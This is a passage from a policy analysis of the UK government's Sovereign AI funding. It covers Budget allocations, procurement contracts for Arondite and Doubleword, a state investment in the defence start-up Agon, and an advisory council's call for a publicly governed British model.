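In the Budget, the chancellor, John Healey, promised another £140 million for Sovereign AI. In techUK's breakdown, the more precise account, £60 million of this goes to the Fund for physical and industrial AI, such as robots, and £80 million goes to buying from British companies. That gives the Fund about £560 million in total. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* described the full £140 million as backing for the Fund, which would bring the total to about £640 million.

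The £180 million procurement programme that ministers now cite, run by Sovereign AI, presumably combines the £80 million with an earlier £100 million competition. Public bodies describe a problem, and companies compete for contracts to develop a solution and test it in real use. The companies keep the intellectual property. One of the problems in the UK government's *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* came from the National Cyber Security Centre, which wanted better ways to judge and limit the risks of AI agents.

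Narayan announced the first two winners on 2 December. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), the defence company Arondite gets £3.1 million and Doubleword, which makes AI cheaper to run, gets £2 million. The two awards together make up less than 3 per cent of the programme's funding.

Arondite's software already helps the Royal Navy and army units plan and run missions, and its contract will let the armed forces swap the software's AI models without replacing the rest of the system. If a supplier withdrew a model, as Anthropic did in June, a commander could use another. Doubleword will spend 18 months giving officials access to open-weight models on British infrastructure. The two contracts are thus small versions of the fallback that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, and neither pays for training a frontier model.

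Doubleword aims to halve the cost per unit of output. It says it has already tripled efficiency on Isambard-AI, so if the halving comes on top of that, the cost would fall to a sixth of the original. The government should publish what officials pay, especially because Sovereign AI had already given Doubleword free compute. A company's first customer is usually some evidence that its product is worth buying, but weaker evidence when the customer is also its backer.

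These contracts don't end Britain's dependence on foreign AI companies. In SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting distinguishes operational from strategic sovereignty. A business or ministry can have operational sovereignty by running open models in Britain and being able to change supplier, but it lacks strategic sovereignty as long as foreign companies control the most capable models.

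### Agon and the move towards defence

On 23 November the Fund and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, an older government fund for technology with military uses, announced their first joint investment. They bought shares in Agon, a start-up building a "virtual battlefield" where developers can train and test autonomous weapons and defences against drones. Real trials are slow and expensive, and it is hard to stage, say, a hundred versions of an attack in which the enemy jams communications.

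Agon raised $70 million from all its investors, at a valuation of $450 million. The size of the state's investment is confidential, but the Fund usually invests between £1 million and £10 million. At that summer's exchange rate, £10 million would have bought about 3 per cent of the company, which would give the government little control. Ministers talk about British capability, but Agon has an office in Berlin and its chief executive, Tristam Constant, talks about building for Europe.

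The money promised between June and December shows how far priorities had moved since 2023.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Supercomputer, chip companies and related skills | £1,118 million, some of it old |
| AI security, including AISI, biosecurity and cyber-defence | At least £415 million |
| Contracts for British AI companies | £180 million |
| Local growth, a healthcare prize and similar schemes | About £128 million |
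| More investment by the Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million |
| Training a general-purpose British model | None announced |

Most of the money goes to infrastructure and very little, so far, to defence. The shift towards defence is clearer in the choice of companies. None of the eight start-ups on the Fund's list in June was mainly a defence company, though Cosine wanted defence customers. By December the Fund had invested in Agon, and Arondite had won one of the first two procurement contracts.

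The shift makes some sense because a small British firm can meet the armed forces' need for secure, offline software without outspending OpenAI. But a military system may have few uses in a hospital or a school, so the wider economic benefit is less certain than ministers suggest.

### The Council's letter

In October the Council for Science and Technology, an independent body of the government's most senior scientific advisers, asked ministers to look again at a British model. It wrote to Narayan that without urgent action Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology, Cyprus Mail reported. The council wanted Britain to keep access to the world's best models and build some capability at home, including by exploring a publicly governed model for researchers, start-ups and public services.

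The council's proposal is close to Wendy Hall's from 2023, but more cautious. It treats a British model as an addition to foreign ones, and asks the government only to explore the idea. A "publicly governed" model would also differ from Cosine's plan for Lumen Sovereign. A public body could decide which data the model learns from and who may use it, whereas Cosine will own Lumen and sell it.

Britain already has a supercomputer, Isambard-AI, that could train a modest version. It could repeat the final training run of the larger Apertus model in roughly seven weeks if it did nothing else, though the experiments beforehand would take longer. The resulting model would be much less capable than the open-weight models that Doubleword is about to offer officials, so the best argument for building it is the same as for Apertus.

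The council also wanted one person in government to coordinate policy on AI sovereignty. Burnham had reorganised Whitehall only three months earlier, partly to give AI clearer leadership, but his scientific advisers evidently didn't think he had settled who was in charge. Narayan seems the obvious candidate, but he would need control of a budget to do the job.
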